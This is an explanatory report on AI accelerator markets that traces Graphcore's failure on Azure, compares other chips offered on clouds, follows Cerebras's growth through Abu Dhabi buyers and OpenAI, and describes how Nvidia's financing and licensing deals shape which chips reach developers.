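Google and Amazon can put their own chips in their clouds, but an independent designer has to persuade a cloud provider to offer its chips. In 2019, Microsoft offered a chip from Graphcore, a British start-up, on Azure. The chip sold badly, and in 2024 Graphcore's investors got back less than they had put in. Intel, Qualcomm and AMD have also had AI chips on large clouds, but of the four companies only AMD went on to sell them in large numbers.

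### A processor with its memory inside

Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles, who had already sold one chip company to Nvidia, began planning Graphcore in January 2012, according to *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down* (Toon, 2026). They founded the company in 2016. *UK Startup Takes On GPUs with Neural Network Accelerator* (Feldman, 2016) reported that in October of that year they announced $30 million of funding and promised a product for the second half of 2017. The first chips reached Microsoft in 2018.

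Graphcore calls its chip an intelligence processing unit (IPU). A GPU keeps most of a model in separate memory beside the processor, and often has to wait for data to arrive. The IPU stores the model in very fast memory on the chip itself, divided among more than a thousand small cores. All the cores work on the data they hold, wait for the slowest to finish, exchange results, and start the next round.

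The founders expected two advantages from this design, the first of which was faster access to memory. *New Azure HPC and partner offerings at Supercomputing 19*, Microsoft's launch post for the Azure machines, lists up to 45 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for each first-generation IPU. Nvidia's V100, the GPU in another machine Microsoft launched the same day, has about 0.9 terabytes a second.

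The second advantage was flexibility. Each IPU core can run a different program, which should help with irregular models, and the chip can keep its cores in use without the large batches a GPU needs.

The tradeoff was less memory. The first IPU held 300 megabytes, so the 16 in an Azure machine held 4.8 gigabytes in total, while the eight V100s in the other machine had 256 gigabytes, about 53 times as much. This seemed tolerable in 2019. BERT Base, a popular language model at the time, has about 110 million weights, which take up 220 megabytes at two bytes each. Training needs several times more memory than that, but still far less than 4.8 gigabytes.

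### From Azure to SoftBank

Microsoft was one of Graphcore's investors, and the two companies' engineers had worked together for over two years before Graphcore's chips launched on Azure. *Microsoft and Graphcore collaborate to accelerate Artificial Intelligence* (Toon, 2019) announced the Azure machines as a preview, with priority for customers working on language models. In it, a Microsoft executive said that such models mattered both for the company's internal work and for its Azure customers. Microsoft therefore seemed to be both a cloud provider for Graphcore's chips and a possible anchor customer.

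Graphcore announced good early results. The company said it had trained BERT Base with Microsoft in 56 hours on eight cards, and that the French search engine Qwant had reported 3.5 times its previous performance on image search. Qwant was using a type of image model that suits the IPU unusually well.

Investors put in more than $700 million altogether and valued the company at $2.8 billion in December 2020. Toon had predicted in 2019 that annual revenue would reach $1 billion by 2024.

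| Year | Revenue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $10 million | Azure preview opens |
| 2021 | $5.0 million | First full year after Graphcore announced its second-generation chip |
| 2022 | $2.7 million | The Times reports the end of the Microsoft deal |
| 2023 | $4 million | Graphcore warns that it may not survive without new funding |

The 2019 figure comes from XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* and the 2021 figure from eeNews Europe's *AI unicorn Graphcore set to cut jobs*. Cherney's *Losses widen, cash needed at chip startup Graphcore, an Nvidia rival* (2023) reports that the company lost $204.6 million before tax in 2022. Its revenue that year was about $2.7 million. Sifted's *Graphcore — bought by SoftBank for $600m+ — made $4m in revenue in 2023* (2024) reports revenue of $4 million for 2023, which was 0.4% of Toon's target for 2024.

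*Graphcore loses Microsoft deal as key investors write down stake value* (UKTN, October 2022) relayed a report in The Times that Graphcore and Microsoft had scrapped their supply deal. Graphcore cut its staff by a fifth to 494 and closed its offices in Norway, Japan and South Korea. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that also controls the chip designer Arm, bought the company in July 2024 for an undisclosed price. *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer* (Shilov, 2024) cites estimates of $400 million and $500 million, and other estimates put the price at a little over $600 million.

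SoftBank has since spent about as much on Graphcore as it paid to acquire the company. In April 2026 Graphcore issued a single share for $457 million. Digital Today reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the money came from SoftBank. It also reported that more would follow. When Toon stepped down on 31 July 2026, the company had nearly 1,000 employees and new engineering centres in Austin and Bengaluru. Knowles had left a year earlier.

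It is much less clear what these engineers are building. Peddie reports in *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank* that Graphcore and the processor company Ampere, which SoftBank also owns, are developing a chip called Izanagi for Stargate, the data-centre programme SoftBank shares with OpenAI and Oracle. Peddie expected it to arrive in 2026. But Toon's farewell post mentions no new chip, and in July 2026 Turing Post still listed the Bow, from 2022, as Graphcore's latest. If Izanagi appears, SoftBank will be able to place it in data centres it partly controls. Graphcore would then be designing something close to an in-house chip, and would not need a cloud provider to risk offering it.

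### Why the IPU didn't sell

Graphcore blamed the wider economy for its poor results in 2022, according to UKTN's *Bristol chip firm Graphcore seeks new investment as losses widen* (2023). The economy may have made it harder to raise money, but it doesn't explain Graphcore's weak sales, because companies were competing to buy AI chips in 2023 and Graphcore still sold only $4 million worth. US export rules also forced it out of China that year, but the IPU was selling badly well before then.

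The end of the Microsoft deal looks more like a result of weak demand for Graphcore's chips than the original cause of it. Losing Microsoft clearly hurt, and Techzine's *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore* quotes the company attributing its 2022 fall in revenue to "lower hardware sales to key strategic customers". But revenue had already halved between 2019 and 2021. Microsoft may have been cutting its orders during those years, which the published totals would not show. Even so, $10 million in the best year is very little for a chip that had a hyperscaler as investor, partner and cloud provider.

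Former employees told Sifted that problems with the usability and maintenance of Graphcore's software caused the Microsoft deal to collapse, according to Turing Post's summary of the interviews. An AI researcher who had worked closely with Graphcore told Turing Post that writing software for Nvidia's GPUs was much easier.

The IPU's design makes this believable. Graphcore's 2023 slides show how about 100 lines of PyTorch or JAX code turn into a graph of roughly a million small steps, and then into a separate program for each of a chip's 1,472 cores. The compiler has to divide the work and data among the cores, with little spare memory to make up for a poor split. Graphcore also had to write its own kernels, while Nvidia's customers could rely on years of hand-written ones.

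By the end, though, Graphcore's software was far from primitive. Graphcore (2024) lists many models already adapted to the IPU, including GPT-2, GPT-J, Stable Diffusion and the speech-recognition model Whisper, and the company had offered tools for analysing a program's performance since 2020. But these adapted models are of limited help to a customer with its own model, and much of this work came after Microsoft's trial had begun. When the Azure preview opened, Graphcore had only initial PyTorch support, with the advanced features due in early 2020. Immature software is therefore a stronger explanation for the early years than for the later ones.

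Memory became a bigger problem as language models grew. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The second-generation IPU held about 900 megabytes, so the weights alone would fill about 390 IPUs, though they would fit on five H100s.

Graphcore offered two ways around this limit: connecting more chips, or keeping part of the model in ordinary memory outside the chip. Kahn (2020), in *Startup Graphcore takes on Nvidia with latest A.I. chip*, reported that the company was pitching the new chip for very large models and could link up to 64,000 of the chips. A 64-chip system had 58.9 gigabytes of memory on its chips and another 1,024 gigabytes outside, which was more than enough for GPT-3. But according to XPU.pub, the IPU could reach the outside memory only through a separate gateway chip, so a model stored there lost the fast access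 that was the reason for buying an IPU.

This cannot explain the weak sales of 2019 to 2021, because few customers were running models that size, but it does help explain why Graphcore gained so little from the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The basic idea has held up better than the product. Amazon's Trainium3SR relies on fast on-chip memory, and Fractile, a newer British start-up, is trying to avoid the trade-off by placing larger memory directly on top of the processor. Fractile raised $720 million in November 2026 (Harold, 2026, *Europe's AI chip moment*), but it doesn't expect to have commercial chips until 2027.

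Some evidence also points to bad strategy. The former employees said that Graphcore had pursued big customers such as Microsoft and realised too late that it was doing better with start-ups. In 2022 it promised a $120 million supercomputer by 2024, which the British government declined to support. It also opened offices from Palo Alto to Shenzhen when its yearly sales were about $5 million.

Graphcore treated at least one small cloud company badly, if its chief executive's account is right. Data Center Dynamics' *HyperAI CEO accuses Graphcore of absurd behavior during tumultuous two-year period* reports that HyperAI complained of late and misconfigured hardware. In early 2023 HyperAI also learned that Graphcore already had an exclusive cloud partner in Europe, G-Core. HyperAI has a grievance, and hindsight may make Graphcore's strategy look more foolish than it was. But the G-Core arrangement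 meant customers could still get IPUs through a cloud after Microsoft had gone, and Graphcore's revenue still barely recovered.

Nvidia kept improving its chips. The second-generation IPU and Nvidia's A100, both released in 2020, were close on 16-bit arithmetic, at 280 trillion and 312 trillion operations a second. The H100 followed in 2022 with 3,341 trillion 8-bit operations a second, six times the IPU's 560 trillion. Graphcore's new chip that year, the Bow, was only about 40% faster than its predecessor. Cherney reported that Nvidia's dominance also made investors reluctant to back direct competitors, so Graphcore struggled to fund a chip that might have caught up.

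Several of these causes probably worked together, and they all affect whether porting software to the IPU would have been worthwhile. Graphcore advertised speeds up to 16 times Nvidia's on some tasks, but XPU.pub judged that the IPU did better on some workloads, worse on others and was not significantly better overall.

The record therefore suggests that demand for the IPU was weak from the start and that the Azure listing did not create any. It can't show how much of the weakness came from software, memory or Nvidia's pace, because a Microsoft engineer comparing the IPU with a GPU would have measured the cost of a given piece of work, which depends on all three. Microsoft's own test results would help, but they are not public.

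Microsoft may also have preferred to spend its money on its own chip, Maia, regardless of how good Graphcore's was. It announced Maia about a year after the Graphcore deal, so its engineers must already have been designing it when the deal ended. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody has produced direct evidence for it.

### Three other chips that got a listing

| Chip | Cloud and machine | Available from | What followed |
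|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore IPU | Azure NDv3 | November 2019 (preview) | Microsoft deal reported over in 2022; company sold in 2024 |
| Intel Habana Gaudi | AWS DL1 | October 2021 | No AWS machine for Gaudi 2; Intel missed its 2024 sales target |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 | AWS DL2q | November 2023 | Qualcomm launched the next generation with a different main customer |
| AMD Instinct MI300X | Azure ND MI300X v5 | May 2024 | Over $5 billion of data-centre GPU sales in 2024, and larger orders since |
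| AMD Instinct MI300X | Oracle BM.GPU.MI300X.8 | September 2024 | Further orders from Oracle for later AMD chips |

Intel, which had far more money than Graphcore, bought the Israeli chip designer Habana Labs for about $2 billion in 2019. AWS promised that machines with eight of Habana's Gaudi chips would give up to 40% better price-performance in training than its GPU machines. But a year later AWS began renting out its own Trainium chips for training, also promising a low price. Intel released two more generations of Gaudi but fell short of the $500 million in sales it had hoped for in 2024. Pat Gelsinger, then its chief executive, partly blamed software that was too hard to use.

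Qualcomm, best known for phone processors, designed the AI 100 for inference. Its AWS machine had eight of the chips with 128 gigabytes of memory between them. It too competed with AWS's own hardware, since AWS had begun renting out machines with its Inferentia2 chip seven months earlier. When Qualcomm announced the successors to the AI 100 in October 2025, it named one customer, Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state.

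AWS listed both chips even though they compete with its own, which is further evidence that it doesn't simply keep rivals out. Neither listing led to large sales, and both chips had to compete with Amazon's for cost-conscious customers. Two cases are too few to establish whether that competition kept sales low.

### What AMD had that the others lacked

AMD had been on Azure as long as Graphcore. The 2019 Microsoft post that introduced the IPU machines also introduced one with AMD's Instinct MI25, intended for virtual desktops. Customers could rent a slice of the GPU with as little as 2 gigabytes of memory. Being on Azure did not make AMD a serious supplier of AI chips, which took another five years.

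Money helped AMD last that long. Its 2022 revenue was about $23.6 billion, mostly from processors and graphics, so it could afford several generations of AI chips that sold poorly. Graphcore had no other product to fund it. But Intel and Qualcomm were also rich, so money can't be the whole explanation.

The shortage of Nvidia GPUs in 2023 and 2024 also cannot explain why AMD's MI300X fared differently from Qualcomm's and Intel's chips. The shortage made buyers more willing to consider an alternative when the MI300X came out, but the AWS machine with Qualcomm chips arrived during the same shortage, and Intel's Gaudi was already available.

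The MI300X also suited the models that buyers wanted to run. It had 192 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the H100, so two could hold a model the size of GPT-3. And because it was a GPU, with software that closely mirrors many of CUDA's functions, developers had less to rewrite than they would have for an IPU. AMD's software was still weaker than Nvidia's.

The clearest difference is who used the chip. Meta, Microsoft and other companies placed large orders for AMD's MI300X to run their own work, and Microsoft used it for OpenAI's models. Microsoft had also hoped to use the IPU internally, but the revenue figures suggest it never did so on a large scale. AWS had Trainium and Inferentia for its internal work, so it had little reason to run that work on Gaudi or Qualcomm machines.

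Cloud listings let developers try these four chips, but a listing alone did not bring in enough users. Only AMD had customers big enough to fill its machines from the start. Even in AMD's case, the listings may not have contributed much, because Microsoft and Meta might have bought the MI300X for their own use anyway.

The four cases are weak evidence about the next chip's odds. Even if they were a random sample, one success in four would give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 1% to 81%. They are not a random sample. They are well known because their makers were famous, raised a lot of money or failed publicly. A quiet, modestly profitable chip on a smaller cloud would be easy to miss, as would the many chips that providers tested and turned down. Without those rejected chips for comparison, it's impossible to tell from these cases how much a listing improves a chip's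 chances.

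## Cerebras: growth through state-backed buyers and AI labs before the clouds

Cerebras, a Californian chip designer founded in 2016, increased its revenue about twentyfold between 2022 and 2025 without the kind of cloud listing that Graphcore had. No hyperscaler rented out its machines during that time. Most of that revenue came from two state-backed organisations in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI has since ordered far more than either. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft signed agreements with Cerebras in 2026, but by early December none had opened a service that runs on its chips.

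### One processor from a whole wafer

A foundry normally prints many chips on a round silicon wafer 30 centimetres across, cuts them apart and discards the faulty ones. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and makes one square processor from it, about 21.5 centimetres on each side. The current chip, the WSE-3, has 4 trillion transistors, 900,000 small cores and 44 gigabytes of memory spread among the cores, according to the prospectus for the company's May share offering (Cerebras, 2026). The founders write that it is 58 times the size of the leading GPU, but they seem to count only one of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's B200. The WSE-3 is about 29 times the size of the whole B200.

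Earlier attempts to sell wafer-sized chips had failed, partly because every wafer has defects. At one defect per ten square centimetres, a chip this size would have about 46, so virtually none would be flawless. Cerebras makes each core so small that losing one hardly matters, builds in spare cores, and routes data around the broken ones.

The WSE-3's cores sit right beside their memory, as in Graphcore's IPU. The chip can read 21,000 terabytes a second from that memory, compared with about 8 for a B200 reading from the memory stacks next to it. It also has far more on-chip memory than the IPU, so GPT-3's weights would fit on eight WSE-3s instead of about 390 second-generation IPUs.

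Even 44 gigabytes is small for today's largest models. Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, would need 25 wafers at one byte per weight, not counting the data each conversation adds. A single server with eight B200s could hold the same weights. Splitting the model between wafers doesn't have to slow it down much, since each wafer can hold a few layers and pass on only a small set of results. But a cloud provider would have to install at least 25 machines to serve its first Ergo customer, and then keep them busy. Kansal (2026), writing for S&P Global, noted doubts about whether the design would stay efficient as models grow.

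### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two stages that place different demands on a chip. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can process them together and use each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each token.

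For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, prefill needs about 20 times as much arithmetic as decode. But decode needs about 500 passes through the weights, while prefill could in principle need only one. Prefill speed therefore depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, and decode speed mostly on how fast it reads its memory.

GPUs partly get around this by decoding for many users at once, so that each pass through the weights produces a token for every user. This makes tokens cheap, but each user waits longer. A wafer can answer a single user quickly without grouping many users together. For Ergo, which uses about 55 gigabytes of weights per token, memory speed alone would allow hundreds of thousands of tokens a second on WSE-3s. Real speeds are in the low thousands, so memory speed is no longer the main limit. The time it takes to pass results between cores and between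 layers of the model probably matters more.

Because the stages differ so much, an operator can run them on different machines, which the industry calls disaggregated inference. A GPU or a Trainium chip processes the prompt and sends its stored results over a network to the Cerebras machine, which generates the answer. The wafers then handle only the stage that suits them best. The network has to be fast because the user waits while the results move.

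### Two buyers in Abu Dhabi

Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020, but they "struggled to find a home", according to its prospectus. A few supercomputing centres and life-science companies bought them. The first large buyer was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose backers include Mubadala, a state investment fund. In July 2023, Cerebras and G42 announced plans for a network of nine supercomputers, starting with one in California that Cerebras would operate. G42 worked with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, to train Arabic language models on Cerebras hardware.

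| Year | Revenue | Largest customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6 million | Supercomputing centres and life-science companies |
| 2023 | $78.7 million | G42, 83% |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | G42, 85% |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | MBZUAI, 62%; G42, 24% |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the filing for an earlier share offering, which Cerebras withdrew in 2025. The later revenue figures also appear in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026), and the customer shares in Stock Analysis' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)*.

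Cerebras diversified little in 2025, as one Abu Dhabi buyer mostly replaced another. G42's purchases fell from about $247 million to $122 million, while MBZUAI spent about $316 million. Sales to everyone else came to about $71 million, up from no more than $44 million the year before. That was much more than Graphcore ever sold in a year, but it would not have paid for a new generation of wafer-sized chips.

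State-backed buyers suited Cerebras in ways a cloud provider would not have. G42 and MBZUAI were buying for their own projects and could plan their models around the hardware. Cerebras's engineers could also concentrate on a few models instead of supporting whatever models outside developers brought. But these buyers exposed Cerebras to political risk, since G42's investment led to a US security review and the machines needed export licences to leave the country.

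To find more buyers like these, Cerebras in November 2025 announced "Cerebras for Nations", a programme to help governments design and build their own AI supercomputers. None of the largest customers it has disclosed since then is another government.

### A cloud of its own

Cerebras could also reach developers by becoming a small cloud provider itself. In 2024 it opened an inference service where customers call open-weight models and pay by the token. As with a hyperscaler's managed model service, customers have no code to port. This is probably the main reason unfamiliar software hurt Cerebras less than it hurt Graphcore, which mostly asked customers to run their own programs on its chips.

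Cloud and other services have become the larger part of Cerebras's business, bringing in $141.9 million of its $210.8 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026). Services revenue was 265% higher than a year earlier, while hardware sales fell by roughly 30%. But much of the growth in services came from OpenAI, so the figures overstate how many ordinary developers use the cloud.

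Other customers are also spending more. *Cerebras电话会* (杨, 2026) reports that Cerebras signed six deals worth over $30 million each in the second quarter, and new agreements with companies such as the design-software firm Figma and the drug maker GSK. Together, the six deals would be worth at least $180 million, two and a half times what all customers outside Abu Dhabi spent in 2025, though some may run for several years.

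Without a hyperscaler, Cerebras also had to find its own buildings and electricity. Dina (2026), in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*, reported in June that a shortage of data-centre space was squeezing the company's profit margins. Its cloud business had a gross margin of 49% in the first quarter, down from 68% a year earlier, with revenue of $82.8 million and direct costs of $42.3 million (Cerebras, 2026). A hyperscaler that put Cerebras machines in its own data centres would therefore provide space and power as well as customers.

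### The OpenAI contract

In January 2026 Cerebras and OpenAI announced a contract worth more than $20 billion, about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. OpenAI agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity, which it said would arrive in stages through 2028. The companies also agreed to design future models and chips together. In February OpenAI released its first model on the hardware, a coding model that it said could generate more than 1,000 tokens a second.

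The contract accounts for most of Cerebras's order backlog, the work customers have contracted for but Cerebras has not yet delivered. The backlog was $24.6 billion at the end of 2025, $25.4 billion in mid-2026 and about $26 billion at the end of September. If OpenAI's share was $20 billion at the start of the year, it made up about four fifths of the total. Cerebras expects core revenue, which leaves out some accounting adjustments, of $940 million to $960 million for 2026 and about three times as much in 2027. Even at the 2027 rate, the backlog would take around nine years to clear, so the company has to grow several times larger still to deliver on schedule.

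Power may limit Cerebras more than chip supply does. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026), a company blog post, mentions 700 megawatts of planned data-centre capacity. That is less than Cerebras has promised to OpenAI alone, though the plan may cover only part of the contract period, and OpenAI could house some of the machines elsewhere.

OpenAI seems to be helping to pay for the expansion. In the first quarter of 2026 Cerebras received a working-capital loan of about $1.0 billion. Its cash-flow statement shows that it set $21.6 million of customer bills against the loan, so the lender must be a customer, almost certainly OpenAI. Cerebras also issued customers warrants (rights to buy its shares at a fixed price) that it valued at $366 million. Amazon and Google invested in the AI developer that uses their chips, whereas here the buyers are financing the chipmaker. The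 orders are real in both cases, but Cerebras's customers are partly paying for a stake in their supplier, so their orders are weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer would pay for the chips.

### Amazon, then everyone else

In March 2026 AWS agreed to put Cerebras's CS-3 systems, which are built around the WSE-3, in its data centres. Trainium chips will handle prefill, the CS-3s will handle decode, and customers will reach both through Bedrock. This suits AWS because it gives Trainium part of the work in a service that Trainium could not have provided so quickly by itself.

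The service has not launched, so nobody outside the two companies can measure its speed yet. The May prospectus said customers would "soon" reach Cerebras through AWS, but in August the company told analysts to expect a launch on Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027.

| Partner | Announced | Chip for prefill | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | March 2026 | Trainium | Launch expected in early 2027 |
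| AMD | July 2026 | AMD GPUs | Running in Cerebras's own cloud |
| Oracle | October 2026 | Not disclosed | Launch planned for 2027 |
| Microsoft | November 2026 | Not disclosed | First revenue expected in early 2027 |
| Nvidia | December 2026 | Nvidia GB300 | First deployments started, customers unnamed |

The partnership with AMD has moved fastest. In August Cerebras said it would deploy the combination by the end of the year, and on 17 November Talpade reported that it was in production and delivered five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed. If prefill took up 80% of the wafers' time, moving it to the GPUs would let the wafers write five times as many answers. If it took up 30%, the gain would be at most about 1.4 times. Counting the GPUs' electricity use would make either gain smaller. The claim is therefore plausible for coding agents, which read long files and write short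 changes, but a chatbot that gets short questions would benefit much less.

Nvidia's agreement covers the same division of labour. Peddie (2026), in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, describes how Nvidia's Dynamo software will schedule the work while Cerebras's software moves the stored results between the machines. Nvidia has also licensed technology from Groq, another designer of fast inference chips, so it does not depend on Cerebras for this. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that the companies published no benchmarks or power figures. The deal could still matter to cloud providers, because most of them already own Nvidia racks and could add Cerebras machines without replacing them.

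Independent tests support the claim that Cerebras is fast, but not the largest numbers in its marketing. The March announcement with Amazon described the chip as more than 20 times faster than the competition. Two months later the prospectus, for which the company is legally liable, claimed up to 15 times the speed of leading GPU-based services on open-weight models. In May 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had measured 2,522 tokens a second per user on Cerebras's service with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, about 2.4 times the 1,038 it measured on a system specially tuned by Nvidia. Most GPU services run well below their top speed to serve more users at once, so Cerebras's lead over a typical service could plausibly be larger. The test did not show which system produced tokens more cheaply.

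### What Amazon's exclusivity leaves to other clouds

Amazon presented the pairing of Trainium and Cerebras as available only through Bedrock, but this restricts other clouds very little, because none of them could have offered Trainium before late 2027 anyway.

A ban on supplying Cerebras machines to other clouds would have mattered much more, but later events make one unlikely. Cerebras has since agreed to work with Oracle and Microsoft, and Talpade's post offers the version with GPUs to any infrastructure partner. AWS might still have priority for some machines, or better prices. Such terms would matter while Cerebras is short of capacity, since OpenAI already has a claim on most of what Cerebras can build.

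The AWS agreement also doesn't oblige AWS to send Cerebras much work. By the time the Cerebras service opens, AWS will have Amazon's own Trainium3SR as an alternative. Cerebras's other agreements give it some protection if AWS prefers its own chip.

It is too early to tell how much the clouds will buy. The new deals may be modest, as Wheatley (2026) infers in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* from the backlog's small rise, from $25 billion to $26 billion, but the backlog is poor evidence of their size. Cerebras said in August that the total left out AWS and other hyperscalers. The September figure also predates Microsoft's deal, signed about a month before the results on 12 November, and the announcement of Oracle's deal in October. The next two quarterly reports should give a better idea.

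### Whether Cerebras needed a cloud listing

Cerebras shows that an independent designer can reach $500 million in annual revenue without a hyperscaler renting out its chip. As with Graphcore and AMD, its sales depended on whether a large organisation wanted to run its own work on the chip.

But each stage of Cerebras's growth depended on at most two or three buyers, which served as its anchor customers in place of a hyperscaler. Without MBZUAI or a replacement in 2025, revenue would have fallen by about a third that year instead of rising by three quarters. The contract with OpenAI then made Cerebras even more dependent on a single buyer. Few start-ups will find a state-backed buyer with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on unfamiliar machines, and only a handful of AI developers could sign a contract the size of OpenAI's.

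Timing also helped Cerebras. It had built its machines by 2020, but demand for very fast answers took off only around 2025, when slow responses began to hold up coding agents. Investors funded the company until then. A designer with equally good hardware but less patient investors might have failed in 2022, and would now be missing from the evidence about cloud listings.

Cerebras's growth is also weak evidence on whether a chip can become a common choice for developers without the clouds. Cerebras expects to earn less in all of 2026 than Nvidia earns in a day. Analysts whose forecasts Kansal collected expect Cerebras's revenue to reach $19.7 billion by 2030. The company is counting on hyperscalers for part of its growth, and its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, describes outside clouds as a third way to reach customers, alongside hardware sales and its own service. That plan is reasonable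 even if Cerebras never needed a cloud listing to survive, because the clouds have the buildings, power and customers that it has had to find for itself.

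## Who else decides: Nvidia, TSMC and the largest AI developers

Companies other than the cloud providers also affect which AI chips reach developers. Cerebras, for example, found its largest customers without a hyperscaler listing its chips. Most cloud providers buy the bulk of their accelerators from Nvidia, nearly every chip designer needs the same factories and memory makers, and a few AI developers place orders large enough to determine what a cloud installs.

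### Who gets Nvidia's chips first

Nvidia's newest GPUs are usually scarce, so the company decides which customers get them first. A cloud that gets a new generation early can attract developers who want it. If Patel was right about why other clouds got the first H100s before AWS, Nvidia has used this power at least once.

Scarcity also hurts other chip designers. An analyst writing for SiliconANGLE advises buyers to get multi-year commitments for specific quantities and to agree on a fallback, such as Nvidia's older Blackwell chips if the newer Vera Rubin ones don't arrive. Buyers who follow this advice commit their money and electricity years ahead, and even the fallback is an Nvidia chip. If a cloud plans to add a gigawatt of capacity and has promised 900 megawatts to Nvidia, a newcomer can compete only for the remaining 100, however good its chip is.

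Nvidia has much less hold over the largest clouds. They accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the latest reported quarter, so cutting one off would be very expensive. Google was among the first to receive Vera Rubin systems even though it was selling TPUs to Nvidia's customers.

### Lending credit to neoclouds

Nvidia has more influence over neoclouds, because it helps many of them pay for their data centres. A neocloud has to persuade lenders to finance its GPUs and a landlord to rent it a building, even though it is a young company that could go bankrupt. Parekh says Nvidia makes both easier. It buys shares in the neocloud, which covers costs that lenders won't finance in full. It also promises to pay some landlords if the neocloud defaults, and to buy some of the finished capacity itself.

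By its July 2026 quarter, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, and had invested or promised to invest more than $7 billion directly in AI clouds. Hudson Labs, which analyses company filings, found that Nvidia's agreements to buy cloud services had roughly doubled in a year to $29 billion, and that some of its newer deals with AI clouds involved sharing revenue. Dina reported in *Huang* (2026) that in October Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, a neocloud that had tried and failed to list its shares.

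This support makes it harder for other chips to compete on price. Yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15% in October, according to Parekh. Suppose Nvidia's backing lets a neocloud borrow at 7% and repay the loan after four years. A $30,000 Nvidia GPU would then cost $38,400 including interest. A rival chip financed at 15% would have to sell for $24,000 to cost the same, so a 20% discount would only offset the higher interest. AMD can afford to offer similar help, but a start-up can't.

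Nvidia has not said that its neocloud deals forbid other companies' chips, and other suppliers can make similar deals. Broadcom, for example, has promised to support the financing of the TPUs that Anthropic leases in Fluidstack's data centres.

### The Ohio data centre

Nvidia's largest guarantee supports OpenAI. Nvidia (2026) announced the terms on 17 August. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, will build and own a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, with the first phases opening in 2028. Nvidia will provide credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 gigawatts, and has an option on another 3.75. It will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. In return, the campus will house only Nvidia's AI systems.

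*Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reported that Nvidia could have to pay up to $105 billion under its OpenAI-related guarantee. Nvidia's guarantees to all partners had a ceiling of $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), so partners other than OpenAI account for about $13 billion. The Ohio guarantee takes effect gradually as construction proceeds.

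Nvidia could earn more from the site than it could lose on the guarantee. SiliconANGLE put Nvidia's revenue at about $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity, which comes to $170 billion for the first phase. At Nvidia's latest gross margin, about $127 billion of that would be gross profit. But if OpenAI ran short of money early on, Nvidia could owe payments on the site and lose the chip sales too.

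Critics call such deals circular because the supplier is helping to pay for its own sales. *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee and, separately, a plan to finance $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning. The final guarantee was much smaller, but *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) described continuing worries that demand for chips was partly artificial. The guarantee suggests that the people financing the site wanted more security than OpenAI's own promise to pay rent for 20 years, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI lacks a use for the chips.

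For other chip designers, the exclusivity matters more than the money. The first phase has more power capacity than AWS added in all of 2025, and no other accelerator can compete for it, including OpenAI's own chip.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia when it made these commitments, resigned as chief executive in November. His interim successor, Colette Kress, told analysts that it was "business as usual" and raised Nvidia's growth forecast for its next financial year from 70% to 75%, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*.

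### The Groq deal

A large company can also license a rival's technology before cloud providers have to choose between their chips. Jonathan Ross, who had led development of Google's TPU, founded Groq in 2016 to make inference chips, which it offered through its own service, GroqCloud. Investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion in September 2025, according to Çıtak's *AI chip startup Groq raises $750 million at a $6.9 billion valuation* (2025). On 24 December, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology, nearly three times that valuation. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives a price of $17 billion.

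The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq could still license its designs to others. But Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other employees moved to Nvidia. Groq stayed independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and GroqCloud kept operating, according to StorageNewsletter's *Nvidia Signed a Special Technology Deal with Groq for $20 Billion*.

Within eight months, Groq went from competing with Nvidia to building a cloud around Nvidia's products. Groq (2026) announced in August that it was raising $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its earlier valuation, with Nvidia planning to take part. Groq is now a certified Nvidia Cloud Partner and plans to expand from 54 megawatts to more than 200 in 2027, partly to serve customers who want large clusters of Nvidia hardware. SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026) reports that GroqCloud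 uses racks of the Groq 3 LPU, the chip Nvidia developed from the licensed technology.

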